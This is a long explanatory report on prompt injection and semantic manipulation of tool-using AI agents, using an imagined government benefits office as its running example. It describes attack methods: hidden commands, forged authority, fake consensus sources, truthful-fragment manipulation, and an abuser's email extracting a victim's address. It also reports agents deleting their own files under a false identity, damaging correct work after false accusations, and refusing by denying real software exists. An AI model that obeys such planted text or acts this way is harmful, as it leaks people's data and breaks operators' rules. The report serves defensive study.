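# Prompt injection and semantic manipulation of tool-using AI agents in government clouds

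## AI agents, prompt injection and government clouds: the basics

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), an AI model that generates text. An LLM receives its instructions in ordinary language, in the same stream of text as the material it works on, so anyone who can add text to that stream can try to change what the software does. With a simple chatbot, the usual damage is a bad answer. An agent, which is an LLM connected to tools such as a mailbox, a database or a web browser, can do more harm because the same attack may lead it to open records it doesn't need or email them to a stranger.

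Agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance written in May 2026 with cyber security agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Many government systems run in cloud services that have passed a formal security review. That kind of review is poorly suited to prompt injection because the attacker doesn't need to break into a server. The attacker writes an email or a web page, the agent reads it during its normal work, and any resulting actions go through accounts and connections that the operator set up on purpose.

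### The agent loop

On its own an LLM turns one piece of text into another and stops. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, separates agents from bare models on this point: an agent keeps state from one turn to the next, carries out plans of several steps and changes its surroundings through tools. Ordinary software joins the model to the tools, and it does so in a loop:

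1. The software assembles the context, meaning all the text the model will get at this step: the operator's rules, descriptions of the tools, the user's request and whatever earlier steps brought in.
2. The model produces text. This is either a final answer or a tool call, a request in a fixed format that names a tool and gives it arguments (a date, a search term, an email address).
3. The software carries out the call, using the agent's own account and permissions, and the tool returns a result.
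4. The software adds the result to the context and goes back to the beginning.

The model uses the mailbox or the database only through other software, which acts on the model's written requests and returns the outcome as more text.

Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, put the loop into a compact notation. Call the user's task $T$, the model $M$, the tool calls $C_1, C_2, \dots$ and their results $O_1, O_2, \dots$ (the O is for "observation"). After $t$ calls, the next one is

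$$C_{t+1} = M(T, (C_1, O_1), \dots, (C_t, O_t)).$$

The next call depends on the task and on every call and result so far. The model produces the final answer $R$ in the same way once no further call is necessary. Yu and colleagues leave the operator's rules out of the formula, but a deployed agent has those rules in its context at every step, alongside $T$. Writing $M$ as a function is also a slight idealisation, because an LLM can give different outputs for the same input. This matters for measurement because an attack that fails once may work on the next try.

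A case worker at a benefits office might ask an agent to check whether an applicant has sent a requested payslip, and to tell the applicant what is still missing. This request is $T$. The first call, $C_1$, searches the mailbox, and $O_1$ is the text of the applicant's latest message. $C_2$ opens the case file, and $O_2$ is the list of outstanding documents. $C_3$ sends the applicant an email, and $O_3$ is the mail system's confirmation. The model then writes a short report for the case worker, and the loop ends. Nobody programmed this sequence; the model produced each call from the contents of its context at that point. This lets agents handle requests that no programmer foresaw, but it also leaves them open to attack.

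In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker alters one of the $O$'s. Suppose the applicant's message contains, below the ordinary text, a passage meant for the agent and not for the case worker. The mailbox tool works correctly and returns the message as it stands, so the model receives an altered result $O'_1$ where a harmless $O_1$ would have been, and the next call becomes

$$C'_2 = M(T, (C_1, O'_1)).$$

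If the attack works, $C'_2$ might search the payment records for someone else's bank details instead of opening the applicant's own file. $O'_1$ also remains an input to the third call, the fourth call and the final report, so a single altered result can affect the rest of the run. The email does not change the task, the model or the operator's rules.

### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile instructions, so they arrive through $T$. For example, a visitor to a public chat window might try to make the chatbot disclose its operator's rules. In an indirect injection, the hostile text is in content that the agent later reads, so it arrives through some $O$. The user is honest and often unaware of the attack.

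US government documents often use the term "agent hijacking". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), works on the security of AI models. CAISI's *Technical Blog* of January 2025 defines hijacking as a type of indirect prompt injection in which malicious instructions, placed in data an agent may take in, cause "unintended, harmful actions". A later CAISI post, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, uses "agent hijacking" and "indirect prompt injection" as synonyms. The difference matters little here, because an indirect injection against an agent with tools is hijacking under both definitions.

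Hostile text can steer an agent without looking like an order. An email might falsely state that an applicant's case has moved to another official at a new address, and the agent might then act on that claim. Semantic manipulation is the broader term for steering an agent through the meaning of what it reads, using false information or claimed authority, with or without an explicit command.

Prompt injection was known privately for some months before it had a name. Preamble, an AI security company, reported it to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, and OpenAI confirmed receipt the same day, according to the timeline in Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by Preamble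 staff and posted on 5 September, reported "a major security vulnerability" in GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time. Neither its title nor its abstract uses the term "prompt injection". Preamble published its account of the disclosure on 22 September.

Willison (2022) named the attack a week later in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, which discussed examples Riley Goodside had posted the day before. Goodside had asked GPT-3 to translate a passage into French, but the passage was an instruction to output something else, and GPT-3 followed it. Goodside then added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain such tricks and told the model not to follow them, but the attack still worked.

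Willison pointed out that developers building applications on GPT-3 wrote a fixed set of instructions and pasted the user's text onto the end. Web developers knew this mistake from SQL injection, in which a site pastes a visitor's input into a database command and the visitor enters part of a command instead of a name. A good remedy for SQL injection is to send the command and the data to the database separately. Willison hoped for something similar for LLMs, but by April 2023 he thought it would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on their current architecture.

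These early cases were all direct, and the stakes were low. When a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, people soon got it to recite its instructions and threaten the president. This embarrassed the startup, but the bot could only post replies.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, set out the indirect form. Until then, they observed, everyone had assumed that the attacker was the person at the keyboard. Once an application fetches web pages, documents or email for the model to read, an attacker can plant text where the application is likely to find it and never touch the application at all. They described several ways to deliver the text:

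- The attacker can leave it on a public page or in a document and wait for a search to bring it up.
- The attacker can send it, for instance by email to a mailbox that an LLM processes.
- The attacker can trick the user into pasting it in. (This one blurs the line between direct and indirect, since the text then arrives through $T$ although the user means no harm.)
- A short injection can instruct the model to fetch a longer one from somewhere else, which makes the attack harder to spot.

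They then tested this mainly on a chat application built on an LLM (GPT-4 or an older OpenAI model), with tools for searching the web, reading the page the user had open, fetching web addresses, reading and sending email, looking up an address book and keeping notes. In one demonstration, an incoming email made the agent read the address book and forward the hostile message to the contacts in it, so that it could spread from agent to agent like a computer worm. In another, the agent saved part of the injected text to its notes. After the researchers reset it, the agent behaved normally until the user asked it to read the notes, and then it followed the attacker's instructions again.

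Greshake and colleagues also attacked a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, by hiding text in the code of a web page that the user had open. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed certain known attack prompts, but it did not block the same kind of prompt when it came from the page. In most cases the model kept following the injected text for the rest of the conversation, as one would expect if an altered result stays in the context. The injected text did not need much detail. One injection told the model only to persuade the user without raising suspicion, and the model came up with the small talk and flattery itself.

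The 2023 paper's demonstrations are good evidence for the mechanism and the range of possible harms, but poor evidence for how often an attack on a current agent would succeed. They show that the attack is possible against a commercial product as well as a mock-up, but the paper gives no success rates. The tools in the test application returned content that the researchers had prepared, and the models date from early 2023. The code-completion tool GitHub Copilot also resisted injections better than the other targets did. Injections aimed at it were very sensitive to the surrounding code and lost much of their effect inside larger programs.

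### How prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, data poisoning and theft of the model

Several other attacks on AI systems get mixed up with prompt injection, and the notation helps to keep them apart.

Jailbreaking means persuading a model to ignore the limits that its developer trained or built into it, often by inventing a scenario in which those limits do not apply. Like direct injection, it works through $T$, but it targets the developer's content policy, and the attacker usually wants text that the model would otherwise refuse to write. Prompt injection targets the instructions of a particular application and may ask for nothing that a model would refuse in another setting. For example, office agents routinely send emails, and whether a particular email is harmful depends on who wanted it sent and what it contains. A model with excellent training against dangerous content could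 therefore still be easy to hijack.

In practice, people use these terms more loosely. Greshake and colleagues count bypassing content restrictions as one use of prompt injection, and some of their own injections contained jailbreak text. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors mention injection and jailbreaks together as techniques that can trick an agent into unauthorised actions.

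Data poisoning, in the sense of corrupting a model's training data, changes $M$. The attacker has to act before or during training, and the damage reaches every customer who uses the model. An injection leaves $M$ unchanged and affects only the agents that read the text. Greshake and colleagues point out that it also takes less technical skill than attacks on the model itself and requires almost no control over the model. Security researchers also speak of "poisoning" an agent's memory or the documents it searches, but those attacks are a form of indirect injection and don't change the weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model).

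Theft of model weights means copying $M$, the developer's product, which typically takes a break-in or an insider. Access controls and encryption protect directly against this theft, but they do much less to stop a hostile email, because the agent opens it with its own valid credentials.

### Government clouds

A government cloud is a commercial cloud service approved for government data. Amazon's AWS GovCloud and Microsoft's Azure Government run in US data centres that are separate from the companies' ordinary regions, and both companies restrict which staff may operate them. Such separation is common, but Google offers much of its government service from its ordinary US data centres and enforces the restrictions in software.

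The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), run by the General Services Administration, is the US government's common process for vetting cloud services. Under the established route, an independent assessor checks a service against a list of security controls from NIST's catalogue. The service is rated Low, Moderate or High according to how much harm a breach would do, and higher levels require more controls. Agencies can reuse the assessment, but each still decides for itself whether to put its data on the service.

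The Defense Department adds its own scale of impact levels. Level 2 is for public and other low-sensitivity information, level 4 for controlled unclassified information, level 5 for more sensitive unclassified information and unclassified national security systems, and level 6 for information classified up to Secret. Levels 1 and 3 no longer exist. A civilian benefits office would normally deal only with FedRAMP.

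Every such approval has an authorization boundary, which is the specific set of servers, programs, databases and connections it covers. A system with a separate approval is outside the boundary even if it constantly exchanges data with the components inside. Officials can use the boundary to see which components someone has examined and who is responsible for them. Text from outside the boundary can still enter the system, as it must in an office that takes applications from the public.

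The law firm Wiley's alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) reports that President Trump's Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in new official documents. According to the alert, existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old term, and the legal definition is unchanged. NIST is already updating its wording, and "SI" in newer federal titles refers to the same technology as "AI" in older ones.

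### The benefits office and its agent

The benefits office from the example above is imaginary, but its agent has roughly the tools that Greshake and colleagues gave their test application in 2023, with more sensitive records behind them. It runs in an authorised cloud. Its connections are these:

| Outsiders can write to | The agent can look things up in | The agent can send data out by |
|---|---|---|
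| applicants' email | case files | email |
| web pages | payment records | web requests |
| a shared upload folder | the staff directory | |
| | internal guidance | |

Each connection has an ordinary purpose. Applicants send questions and put payslips and tenancy agreements in the upload folder. The agent reads web pages to check, for example, whether an employer exists. It needs the case files and payment records to answer questions about a claim, the staff directory to pass difficult cases to the right person, and the internal guidance to apply the eligibility rules. It replies to applicants by email, and to fetch a web page it must send a request to the server that hosts the page.

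The office has also written rules for the agent, which the software puts into the context at every step. Under one rule, the agent may tell an applicant only about that applicant's own case. But the agent's account can open any case file, because any case may come up, and can send mail to any address, because applicants use all sorts of addresses. Emailing one family's payment history to a stranger would be a policy bypass, because it would break the office's rule while staying within the agent's technical permissions. It would also be exfiltration, the movement of data to someone not entitled to it.

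The attacker in this example has no password and no access to the office's network. They may be a fraudster, a private investigator, or an abusive former partner looking for an address. They only need to put text in one of the three places in the left-hand column, which anyone with an email account can do. Security engineers call the agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that has privileges and is induced to use them by someone who lacks them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors give the example of a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. A malicious actor exploits the agent to change contracts and approve payments, and the audit logs look legitimate because every action took place under a trusted agent's identity. The benefits office's logs would likewise show an authorised account searching the payment records and then sending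 an email, both of which are routine for that account.

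## How text an agent reads changes what it does

### Database commands and LLM prompts

The standard remedy for SQL injection is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the data separately. On a benefits website where people look up a claim by surname, the site's software first sends a command in SQL, the usual language of databases, with a gap where the surname belongs. The database engine works out the command's structure, such as which table to search and which column to compare. The software then sends the surname as a value to fill the gap. If a visitor types SQL instead of a surname, the engine searches for a person with that text as their surname.

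An LLM has no such gap. The software turns the entire context into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model calculates a probability for each possible next token:

$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n).$$

For the benefits office's agent, the rule about discussing only an applicant's own case might occupy tokens 200 to 230, and a stranger's email tokens 5,000 to 5,400. The model uses all of these tokens as inputs to the same calculation, along with the tool descriptions, so a false description can also steer the agent. Developers insert special markers to show where the operator's rules end and a tool result begins, and they train models to give the rules more weight. But the markers are also tokens, and no separate mechanism enforces the learned weighting, so text in the email can still affect the next tool call.

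On 8 December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. The article argues that current LLMs enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, because "there is only ever 'next token'". Researchers try to detect injections, train models to prioritise genuine instructions, or mark which text is data. In David C's view, all of these methods try to add a distinction that the technology itself lacks, so there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

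David C worried that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection could lead developers to expect a similar fix and carry on building. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. The victims included Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government, according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*. David C warned of a similar wave of breaches if developers now build LLMs into most applications without planning for prompt injection.

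*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), a paper by database researchers, also treats prompt injection as a data-flow problem, a question of which text may reach the prompt. It describes an agent that has to summarise a shop's products, reads a hostile product description and deletes a database table. A parameterised query would not have kept that description out of the prompt. The database can store and return the hostile text as harmless data, and the danger arises when the agent's software adds it to the prompt.

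David C recommended thinking of an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". In the textbook case of a confused deputy, a compiler (a program that translates code) has permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission tells the compiler to save its output to that file, and the compiler overwrites the bills. The compiler can prevent this by opening the output file with the user's permissions instead of its own.

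That remedy works because the compiler can tell who made each request, but an agent's next tool call is generated from everything in its context. In ordinary software, the code determines where data goes, so security tools can follow untrusted data through the program. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) points out that every input to an LLM can influence the output to some extent, which makes this tracking ambiguous.

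David C advised assuming that some attacks will succeed and limiting the damage with safeguards outside the model. David C also endorsed a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison, who named prompt injection, and Baibhav Bista. The rule is that while an LLM processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The benefits agent could then do only what an applicant could do while that applicant's email was in its context. This would stop many attacks, but it would also prevent the agent from doing much of its ordinary work. David C suggested that an LLM may be the wrong tool where an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

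### Does "no inherent separation" mean no reliable separation?

LLMs process their instructions and the outside text they read in the same way, but this doesn't necessarily mean that training and surrounding software can't stop them from obeying instructions in that text. Most human clerks follow a manager's orders and not those in a stranger's letter, even though they read both with the same eyes.

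Training has made models somewhat better at separating the instructions they should follow from the text they read. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that early attacks could be as simple as adding instructions to a Wikipedia article, which models often followed without question, and that newer models are less vulnerable to this. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), Chen, Ren and colleagues hid commands in web pages, and the attacks succeeded in 0.3% of cases on average across 13 models.

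A parameterised query protects against injection however hard the attacker tries, but a low success rate gives less protection as attempts add up. If an injection works 1% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, chance of at least one success. Real attackers can also learn from their failures.

In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much attackers gain by adapting to a defence. Their defence checks each proposed tool call by rerunning the agent's step on a copy of the tool results in which a model has rewritten orders as neutral description. If the second run produces no equivalent call, the software blocks the original. Four kinds of fixed attack had a success rate of 0%. When an automated attacker with full knowledge of the defence refined its text over many attempts, the rate rose to 6.6% with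 Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model. Rival defences that had done well against fixed attacks did much worse against adaptive ones, which succeeded between 29.5% and 82% of the time.

Software around the model can impose a stricter separation. CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, has the model plan the agent's steps before any outside text arrives. This is much closer to a parameterised query, whose structure is complete before the untrusted value is added. In the fixed-attack tests by He and colleagues, CaMeL also held the attack success rate to 0%, but it reduced the agent's usefulness by about 20% and used about five times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. The NCSC post cites the same line of work with approval, so CaMeL is consistent with David C's argument, but it counts against the more fatalistic reading that no design can separate instructions from data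 at all.

I think this drawback points to a deeper difference from SQL. Nobody wants a surname to change what a database command does, but people often want an agent to decide what to do based on what it reads. He et al. give the example of a user who asks an agent to read a web page and email Alice if it is in English, and Bob if it isn't. A plan made in advance can include both branches, but it's much harder to plan for "deal with whatever this letter raises". And if the user says "complete the to-do list in this file", anyone who can edit the file can choose the agent's actions. AttriGuard's evaluation excludes such requests because no defence can identify the illegitimate items on the list without knowing more about what the user wanted.

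David C's prediction would fail if someone built an agent that completed roughly as many ordinary tasks as an unprotected one, with a proof that untrusted text cannot change its actions beyond what the user delegated. CaMeL partly provides that guarantee but is less useful, while AttriGuard loses only about 3% of usefulness but has no proof. Without a proof, the next best evidence against the prediction would be a long public contest in which skilled attackers know the defence, have unlimited attempts, and still fail on new tasks. A proof that no next-token predictor can learn a reliable boundary would confirm the prediction, but the post offers no such proof and its wording is hedged accordingly. For now, the engineering advice is well supported, but the evidence is not strong enough to justify the word "inherently".

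### Rules in the prompt and permissions in software

An operator can restrict an agent by writing a rule in its prompt or by limiting its permissions. The model weighs a prompt rule against everything else in its context. Ordinary software checks permissions before it carries out a tool call, and nothing the model has read affects the result. If the benefits agent's account had no access to payment records, no email could get the agent to open them.

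*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested the weaker kind of limit, one enforced by the model rather than by software, in an agent built on Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a standard that lets agents make purchases and protects them with cryptography. The attack used a false identity to try to obtain another user's data. In ten trials, the agent disclosed the data twice, made partial attempts to reach it three times and did nothing wrong in the other five. The attack didn't have to break the cryptography, because the model decided whose data to fetch before the cryptography applied. Ten trials are too few for a reliable rate, but the inconsistent results show that the limit did not work like a software check, which would have given the same answer every time.

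OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer gives the worker rules but expects some customers to get away with lying, so its systems also cap how much the worker can refund. The benefits office has given its agent rules but no similar limit on what the agent can do.

Suppose a woman has left an abusive partner and claimed benefits from a new address, which he wants to find. He emails the benefits office, posing as an applicant with a question about a missing payslip. Further down the email, he writes a passage meant for the agent, claiming that the woman's case is linked to his and asking for a reply with the contact details on both. A case worker then asks the agent to answer the day's routine enquiries, including his.

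| Tool call | Check by the software | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Read the new message | May this account read the mailbox? | Yes |
| Open the woman's case file | May this account open case files? | Yes, any of them |
| Email a reply to the man | May this account send mail to this address? | Yes, to any address |

The office allows the agent to tell applicants only about their own cases. The reply breaks this rule, but no single line in the table shows a problem. It is normal to open the woman's file when she makes an enquiry, and to email the man about his own claim. Whether a reply follows the rule depends on both who receives it and whose information it contains, but the software checks one call at a time.

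In the notation from before, let $p(C_i) = 1$ if the software permits call $C_i$, and let $r(C_1, \dots, C_n) = 1$ if the run as a whole follows the office's rules. A policy bypass is a run in which

$$p(C_i) = 1 \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{but} \quad r(C_1, \dots, C_n) = 0.$$

The office could move part of $r$ into software. For instance, the mail tool could block emails that send anything from a case file to an address that isn't on that file. But somebody has to foresee the need for this, and the software has to track which file the words in the email came from. Other rules, such as a duty to disclose no more than an enquiry requires, are hard to turn into code.

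Removing the tools that the task doesn't need would not have protected the woman either. He et al. distinguish between control-flow and data-flow attacks. A control-flow attack needs a tool that the user's task does not, as when an agent that should be summarising email sends money. A data-flow attack uses only the tools already in use and changes the arguments that the agent passes to them. The man's attack was a data-flow attack, because answering an enquiry normally involves the mailbox, a case file and an email, and the attack changed only which file the agent opened and what it wrote. He et al. consider data-flow attacks harder to defend against because they need no extra tools.

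*Prompt Flow Integrity* defines similar terms slightly differently. In an unsafe data flow, untrusted text affects a tool's arguments or the final answer, and in an unsafe control flow, it affects the choice of the next action. By these definitions, the man's email caused both. The paper also notes that an attacker may not need to give an instruction, because an agent trying to be helpful can turn a piece of information into an instruction for itself.

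### Steering an agent without a command

The man could drop the passage addressed to the agent and write as the woman from a new email account, mentioning that she has lost access to her old one. A human reader would see an ordinary message. If the agent updates her contact details and sends her next letter to the new address, each step in its reasoning is sensible given what it has read, but the woman is in danger because she didn't write the message.

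This is a clear case of semantic manipulation. *AI Agent Traps*, a classification of attacks by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes it as corrupting an agent's reasoning "without issuing overt commands". In practice it overlaps with prompt injection, and the paper's category includes malicious instructions presented as educational or hypothetical material.

Many documented attacks are close to that border. He et al. wrote an injection in the form of a company procedure for new staff, requiring someone to collect the messages from every Slack channel and send them to an outside website for an audit. It contained none of the usual override phrases, and it got past PromptArmor, a tool for detecting injections. OpenAI describes an attack, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that used an email about a company restructuring. The email said the recipient's assistant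 had "full authorization" to retrieve and process employee profiles. With one particular request from the user, the attack worked 50% of the time. Both texts ask for something, but much of their effect comes from a forged approval.

A false identity can be just as effective. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents their own email accounts, files and access to the chat service Discord, and had twenty researchers probe them for two weeks. One researcher changed their display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent noticed the deception in their existing channel, but when the researcher opened a new private channel under the same name, it accepted the false identity, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and reassigned administrative access. The scale of the damage is partly due to how few restrictions these agents had, but the mistake about identity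 does not depend on that.

An agent's suspicion is of limited use if it checks with the wrong person or account. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes two other cases from the same experiment. In one, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset without authority. In the other, two agents rightly distrusted an email but tried to verify the owner's identity by messaging the account that might have been compromised.

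False information about the past can also make a harmful action look normal. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) reports experiments on an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. After a made-up refund habit was planted in its memory, the agent treated unauthorised batches of refunds as routine. After a false backup address was planted in the owner's profile, the agent uploaded credentials to it. The agent still recognised the credentials as sensitive, but it believed the owner had approved the destination.

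More capable models aren't necessarily better at resisting misleading text. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) reports that agents falsely accused of making errors damaged their correct work in up to 60.06% of runs. Weaker models tended to admit to the supposed error and then make the harmful change. Stronger models often checked the records first, found evidence that the work was right, and damaged it anyway.

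### Experiments with false evidence

Chen and colleagues ran the most direct comparison between commands and false evidence. They wrote 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology that invited a recommendation, and chose a product or service for the attacker to promote. Agents searched a stored set of real Google results in which the researchers had replaced either the top result or the top three. An attack succeeded if another LLM judged that the agent's answer recommended the attacker's product. The researchers ran 264 attacks on each of 13 models.

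| What the researchers planted | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Commands hidden in a page's code | 0.3% |
| A false preview in the search results, above a neutral page | 1.2% |
| False evidence hidden in a page's code | 2.4% |
| One page with forged institutional authority | 14.2% |
| Three pages that appear to agree independently | 24.8% |
| An authoritative page, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% |

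The table somewhat exaggerates the difference between commands and evidence, because the two most successful attacks also used three pages instead of one. Comparing the two kinds of hidden text is fairer, because they were in the same places on identical pages. On Gemini 3 Flash, hidden commands worked in 1 of 44 cases (2.3%) and hidden evidence in 8 of 44 (18.2%). But that model accounts for more than half of all the successes with hidden evidence, and most of the other models ignored both kinds of hidden text. The commands were also fixed in advance, so their 0.3% success rate does not measure how well a determined attacker's commands would work.

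On Gemini 3 Flash, the fake consensus worked more often as the number of apparently separate sources grew, from 39% of the time with one planted page to 55% with two and 77% with three. Extra copies of the same page made almost no difference. When the citation chain failed, the answer still moved noticeably towards the attacker's claim in 15% of cases.

Gemini 3 Flash recommended the attacker's product in 31.4% of all attacks, GPT-5.4-mini in 0.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. But GPT-5.4-mini did not show the same resistance in a related task, in which the agent had to recommend an add-on for OpenClaw. With three planted sources, it recommended a nonexistent add-on and gave the command to install it in all ten cases. Sonnet refused every time, but it was also unhelpful when there was no attack. In eight of ten clean cases, it denied that OpenClaw, or a real add-on for it, existed.

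All of these figures apply to an attacker who has already got the pages to the top of the search results. Doing that on the open web takes more work than getting a document into the benefits office's upload folder.

Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, tested fact-checking on five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each agent received ten passages about a claim and had to reach a verdict or abstain. Among the verdicts, 7.9% were wrong when the passages were clean, 40.2% when one of the ten was false, and 55.8% when three were. Five false passages raised the error rate only slightly further. The agents had no other source to consult, so the experiment shows how agents behave when they have to rely on what they are given. Zhan and colleagues see a paradox in how developers teach models to defer to outside sources. This deference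 is meant to stop models inventing things, but it also exposes them to anyone who can supply a source.

False passages in the neutral style of a news agency led to wrong verdicts in 54.8% of cases, compared with 42.4% for the academic style and 36.9% for rumours. The researchers had expected the academic style, which is formal and heavy with citations, to be the most persuasive. They suggest that training has made models more likely to reject text written in an obviously persuasive style than plain statements.

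*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) reports a different ranking. Its agents chose restaurants and building contractors in a simulated market where some businesses advertised fake awards, invented reviews or scare stories about competitors, and others used prompt injections. GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable to several of these tactics, and businesses using injections often received all of their payments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost completely unaffected. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted the fake awards and reviews fairly well but was more vulnerable to a strongly worded injection. Whether false evidence works better than commands therefore depends on the model and the task. The stronger injections also combined commands with false claims about health closures and fraud investigations.

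### Misleading an agent with true statements

Fact-checking each statement would stop some of these attacks, but two recent papers from the University of Liverpool and its partners show how to mislead an agent without lying. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) took 1,090 rumours from six news events on Twitter. For each rumour, a team of AI agents selected true fragments from the record and arranged them into a series of posts that hinted at the rumour without stating it as fact. In one case, the posts placed a police officer at the start of the 2015 Charlie Hebdo attack and later reported his death. The agent reading them concluded that he was the first victim, although the posts did not establish the order of the deaths.

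Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. Acceptance stayed above 50% when five copies of an agent were polled or a judge reviewed their reports, presumably because all five had read the same posts and made the same inference. On the Charlie Hebdo rumours, the full method reached 77.0% acceptance, compared with 26.8% for a single agent with one prompt. The study measures acceptance of claims that no single fragment established. Some of those claims may turn out to be true, so accepting one does not necessarily mean believing a falsehood.

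Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, reduced the manipulation to a single sentence. The sentence adds a qualification, grounded in the source material, that weakens one link between the evidence and the right answer, without stating a conclusion or giving an order. In a code review example, the model correctly judged a piece of code vulnerable. After reading a note pointing out that one memory operation stayed within its limits, it changed its verdict to safe with 98% confidence, although the actual flaw was elsewhere and remained.

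A simple model in the paper explains why one sentence can be enough. Let $\gamma$ be the lead of the correct answer over a rival answer, and let $d$ be the part of that lead that comes from one particular inference. If a truthful sentence can weaken the inference by at most a fraction $\eta$, it can put the rival ahead when

$$\eta d > \gamma.$$

Suppose the correct answer leads by 0.2 and one inference contributes 0.5 to its score. Weakening that inference by half removes 0.25, so the wrong answer wins. The attacker therefore looks for an inference that contributes a lot to the score and has a genuine limitation. Real LLMs don't add up scores this neatly, so the researchers tested the idea separately on 18 of them.

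The attacker had up to ten tries per question. Of the answers that were initially correct, the attack reversed an average of 54.9% for proprietary models and 80.0% for open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download). For GPT-5.6-terra, it reversed 47.6% on medical questions and 42.9% on code. When the attacker had to choose one sentence without seeing the model's reactions, the figures fell to 26.8% and 20.5%. LLM judges that looked for the added sentence identified it in only 6% to 9% of cases.

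The medical results are more convincing than the code results. Half of the code samples were vulnerable, so guessing would give 50% accuracy, and several open models scored barely above that before any attack. Correct answers that were close to guesses are easy to overturn. The attacker also knew the question, the evidence and the right answer, which is more than most outsiders would know about a benefits case.

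### Why a filter may have nothing to find

A filter that looks for instructions can catch text that resembles one, but the arranged fragments about Charlie Hebdo contain no instructions, and neither does an email with a new contact address. Franklin and colleagues warn that semantic manipulation can evade filters built for overt attacks. OpenAI goes further and compares detecting a well-made attack to detecting a lie, "often without necessary context".

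The missing context can make detection from the text alone impossible. Suppose the woman and her former partner each send the benefits office a message, and the two messages differ only in the new address they give for her. A filter cannot determine from the messages which address is hers. The office needs evidence from outside the text, such as whether she confirms the change when someone rings the number already on her file.

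Some researchers have begun to look for such checks. Chen and colleagues argue for software that records where a claim came from and tests whether sources that agree are independent. In the study of true fragments, Hu and colleagues built a monitor that checks whether any single post directly supports the conclusion. It improved the accuracy of four models by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. The monitor would help less against the man's email, which directly supports the false conclusion. For false accusations, *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* tested a gate that relies on live signals, and it cut the harm by 74% in replayed runs.

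An operator could also make the agent more suspicious in general, but the agent would then be more likely to reject true information. Zhan and colleagues found that cautious wording such as "results suggest" roughly doubled the rate at which models rejected true claims, from 6.8% to 14.5%, and did not clearly help them spot false ones. Benefits applicants have often just moved, lost a phone or changed their email address. An agent that treated every message reporting such things as an attack would fail many of the people the office is meant to serve.

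## How data leaves through the agent's own tools

### Three conditions for a leak

An attacker who has misled an agent still needs a way to get the data. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) argued that this kind of theft requires an agent with three features: access to private data, exposure to text that an outsider can write, and the ability to send data out. The benefits office's agent has all three. If any one were missing, an attacker could not steal data this way, however badly the model behaved.

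For the benefits office, each removal would make the agent less useful. Without access to case files and payment records, the agent couldn't leak anything secret, but it also couldn't answer questions about a claim. If it read only text written by staff, outsiders couldn't manipulate it, but most of its job is dealing with applicants' letters. The office would also have to keep applicants' words out of the case files, because an applicant's statement is still an outsider's text after a case worker pastes it into a file.

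Removing every means of sending data out would probably reduce the agent's usefulness the least. Case workers would have to send replies and check employers' websites themselves, but the agent could still find files and draft letters. According to Willison, vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route through which data could leave. This prevents data theft, but a hostile email could still lead the agent to alter a record or give a case worker a false summary.

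Microsoft has made a similar trade-off in its government clouds, where its assistant Copilot has web search off by default. Jones (2025), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot is now available in GCC-High*, explains that this keeps sensitive data inside the approved environment, but adds that turning web search on "will improve the quality of Copilot responses".

### From an uploaded payslip to an outgoing email

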